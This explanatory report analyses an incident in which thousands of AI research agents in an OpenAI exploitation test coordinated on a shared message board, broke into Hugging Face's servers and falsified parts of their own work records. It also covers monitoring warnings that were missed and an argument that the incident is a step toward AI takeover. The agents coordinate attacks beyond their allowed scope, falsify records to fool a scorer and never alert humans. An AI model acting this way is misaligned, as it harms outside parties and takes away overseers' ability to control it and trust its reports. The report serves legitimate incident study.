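OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of those in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

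By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. There were "tens of thousands" of agents in total, which means at least 20,000, so at most about 6% of them joined the board. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, about 53% shared information or ideas, 27% asked for something, and only 5% dealt with coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait.

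### What the investigators could see

OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues published separate reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their six days at OpenAI beyond the free computing credits. OpenAI set the period they examined, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions to investigate. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, or a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems by agents. OpenAI could also remove confidential details and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the removals took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

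The 285 or so records they had at first contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. They later received a much fuller set, and could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in that set.

A more serious weakness is that Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their reading, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Their counts of what agents did and why are therefore rough.

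### A few discoveries and hundreds of users

According to Wijk and colleagues, two agents made the discoveries that gave the agents access to Hugging Face's systems. On 10 July, one of them posted the exposed Hugging Face credentials on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers give up private data. That afternoon, a second agent ran its own commands on those servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

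Sharing matters a great deal when an attack needs more than one discovery. Suppose it needs two, and each of 700 agents has an independent 1 in 700 chance of making each one. If the agents share what they find, the chance that at least one of them makes a given discovery is 63%, so the group has both about 40% of the time. If they are isolated, a single agent has to make both, and the chance that any of the 700 does so is about 1 in 700.

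The other agents' contribution is harder to judge in this case. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to an instance of the research model, but also describes agents reusing credentials and methods that others had posted. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

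Setting up a board took much less luck than breaking into Hugging Face. Agents created one on the afternoon of 8 July. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about it created another, which became the main board. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

### How finds spread

Many of the agents' discoveries were easy to check. When one agent suggested a way to generate the flag for any task, another retrieved its own flag from its target and confirmed that it matched the generated one. When the first route to Hugging Face's private data appeared on the board, a second agent reproduced it and posted its own version. Hundreds of agents dropped their other work only after that, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

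To spread, a discovery also had to be easy to reuse. Agents were looking for ways to falsify parts of the records of their own work, and at least three seem to have succeeded before the agent whose method spread. That agent posted ready-made code with instructions, which the others apparently had not done. Nearly a hundred agents later repeated its results.

The group was much worse at judging things it could not test. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it never learned how that answer was scored. Some agents tried to arrange for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted. Several of the first reports were false alarms that the agents had set off themselves. Agents also used a handful of cases to predict when their environments would next crash and restart, and the predictions they acted on were wrong.

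### Runs given up for the group

Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its environment had crashed and restarted. Other agents hoped to trigger such restarts on purpose, as part of a plan to swap their targets for easier ones. One agent urged another to try it. The second agent announced its experiment and never posted again. Within ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

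The volunteer lost its whole run, but the group lost only one agent and gained a warning that protected the rest. If an experiment ruins one run and raises 500 other agents' chances of success by one percentage point each, the group gains five successes on average. An agent working only for itself would not make that trade. The board had recruiters, whose job was to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run risky experiments. One agent also agreed to end its run early though it had a very large budget left.

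Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they had already seen a generated flag and believed the scorer would find it in their records and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so some volunteers gave up runs they could have passed by submitting that flag.

At least one agent put its own result ahead of the group. The agent that had first suggested sending back information about the scorer set up its own experiment, then deleted it minutes before submitting because it decided the experiment might spoil its result.

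### Notes that outlasted their author

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The older agent decided that the new one could take over the research and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent saw from the notes that the older one had already examined one part of the code, so it skipped that work.

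It then became the group's main organiser. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. The handover let a project continue after the agent that began it had used up its budget.

A restart could erase an agent's memory of its recent work, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it couldn't remember writing.

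The longest carry-over of work between agents came after the attack, on 19 July, when agents running a different research model found files that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server and used them to regain administrator access. Most of the leading agents in the attack had stopped running a week before, and nobody had asked the later agents to continue the earlier agents' work.

### Days of work on an imaginary check

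The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. The notes also passed on this belief. The board's founder told its successor that the scorer was strict about how flags were obtained. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board was about getting past the imagined check.

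The attack resulted from the same mistake. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find solutions to their tasks. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues judged that about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or records of other runs. They warn that the two aims were often hard to separate.

Adding more agents did not correct the belief. They were mostly copies of one model, they had read the same paper, and they repeated the conclusion to newcomers. Only submitting a generated flag would have shown that the belief was false, and an agent that tried this would have stopped running before it could tell the others the result.

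This error made the agents both less successful and more dangerous. If they had known how OpenAI would score them, they could have submitted their flags within hours, and most would have had little reason to attack anybody. Instead, hundreds of agents kept looking for a way around an obstacle that didn't exist, and their search led them into another company's systems. This is a counterexample to the original argument from unreliability, which holds that mistakes limit harm.

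### Ignored holds and mistaken identity

The agents invented rules for working together. An agent could claim a task, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. This sometimes worked well, as when one team's shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it then stopped responding. A teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown, and replaced the missing file when no one objected. The first agent later returned and thanked it.

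At other times the rules failed. One agent noted that many others were ignoring a hold. Another had asked everyone to leave its work alone, but found that somebody had overwritten it. A third proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied.

Agents also duplicated effort, as in the compiler project, and the main organiser complained about it. For example, two agents separately invented personal mailboxes to cope with the volume of messages, and nobody used the first one.

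On 13 July, an agent confused two names and posted as another agent, which set off an action nobody wanted. The agents responded by signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let a reader check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents adopted this within hours, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. One agent still seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

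Studies of agents working together have found the same failures, but here they hindered the attackers less. A team building one program needs all its parts to fit, whereas the attackers could waste most of their effort and still get in, because one agent's success was enough to let in the others.

### Why so few agents stayed out

Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours when it began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. They generally knew it was wrong. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue.

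A few agents held back. One recognised another agent's activity as malicious and kept out of it. A second decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea on the grounds that it would manipulate a person.

No agent is known to have warned a human, though a search of about 1,300 records found between three and six that considered it. The large number of agents should have helped OpenAI, because one warning might have been enough. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, at least one would almost certainly have done so. Their silence suggests that they shared a disposition, and perhaps also an obstacle, since some saw no way to reach a person. Correlation between copies usually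 makes repeated attempts less useful to an attacker, but here it also made a warning less likely.

### What noticing the agents achieved

OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour at least three times before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

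OpenAI responded more strongly to the outage on 4 July. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline, closed the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. It also moved to a fresh server, which erased about eight weeks of messages. The first runs in Wijk and colleagues' records began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents had a new board by 16:00 the next day.

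The wipe removed the messages, but the agents still had reasons to write them because the tasks were still impossible and the agents still shared a server. The research model had also trained while the earlier boards existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that, as training went on, agents had shared data they should have kept to themselves far more often. The habit was therefore probably in the model's weights, which a new server would not change.

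The earlier model of a race between success and notice assumes that the first failure defenders notice ends the campaign. Three warnings did not end this campaign, because noticing an agent only helps if the response removes what drives it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not understand the message board's importance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. With the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

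Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection four days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this happened when OpenAI asked for some credentials to be cancelled and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once. The eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI had not yet linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so there is no sign that anybody stopped them because of it.

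Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some treated their cancelled credentials as a temporary fault and waited.

Wijk and colleagues did not establish that the agents got what they wanted from the break-in. OpenAI writes that the group "successfully completed its objectives", which may be a fair description of the break-in itself. The agents found no general way past the imagined scorer during the period under investigation. Those assigned to look for a link between Hugging Face and their test targets found none. Many agents probably had no chance to submit an answer before their runs ended, and the investigators did not study what the others submitted.

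The two reports also differ on whether the agents corrupted the evidence. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the records OpenAI gave them, or about 7%. All of these were small, obvious tests by agents trying to fool the scorer, and more careful falsification would have been harder to spot.

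### A step towards takeover or a badly built test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, argues in a personal essay that this incident is more than halfway to a full AI takeover, by a route that begins with control of the AI company itself. She measures from six months earlier, when the typical case of AI cheating involved a single agent that edited a test or read an answer file. After another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception, she thinks agents might try to keep a hidden group running inside the company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. Such a group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch it, while the company handed over more and more of its work. She also fears that later groups will hide better, which may make this the last clear warning.

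Several findings support her. The agents continued projects after individual runs ended, gave up their own results for the group, and didn't report one another. The events of 19 July show that a newer model can pick up where an older one stopped, a step required for her scenario.

Other findings weigh against her view. The agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, and they were conspicuous, having crashed a server. They were trying to pass a test rather than preserve themselves, and the attack faded once OpenAI's computers stopped running the agents that led it. "More than half of the way" is also a judgement made without a defined scale, and the remaining steps may be much harder than the ones so far.

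OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

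Other sources put more weight on OpenAI's conduct. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The impossible tasks and the shared server explain well why the trouble began and how it spread. Properly separate sandboxes would probably have prevented this attack. But the tasks and the server don't explain why nearly every agent that saw the attack joined it, knowing that it was out of bounds. The word "rare" is also hard to accept, because agents built message boards in May and June and at least twice on 8 July, and OpenAI admits that it can't ensure that every training task is solvable.

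The hundredfold reduction is the best evidence that ordinary users face much less of this behaviour, but it comes from early experiments on one test. A company that ran a hundred times as many sessions would also see the same number of attempts as before the reduction. Whether the agents could combine those attempts would depend on whether they again had somewhere to leave messages.
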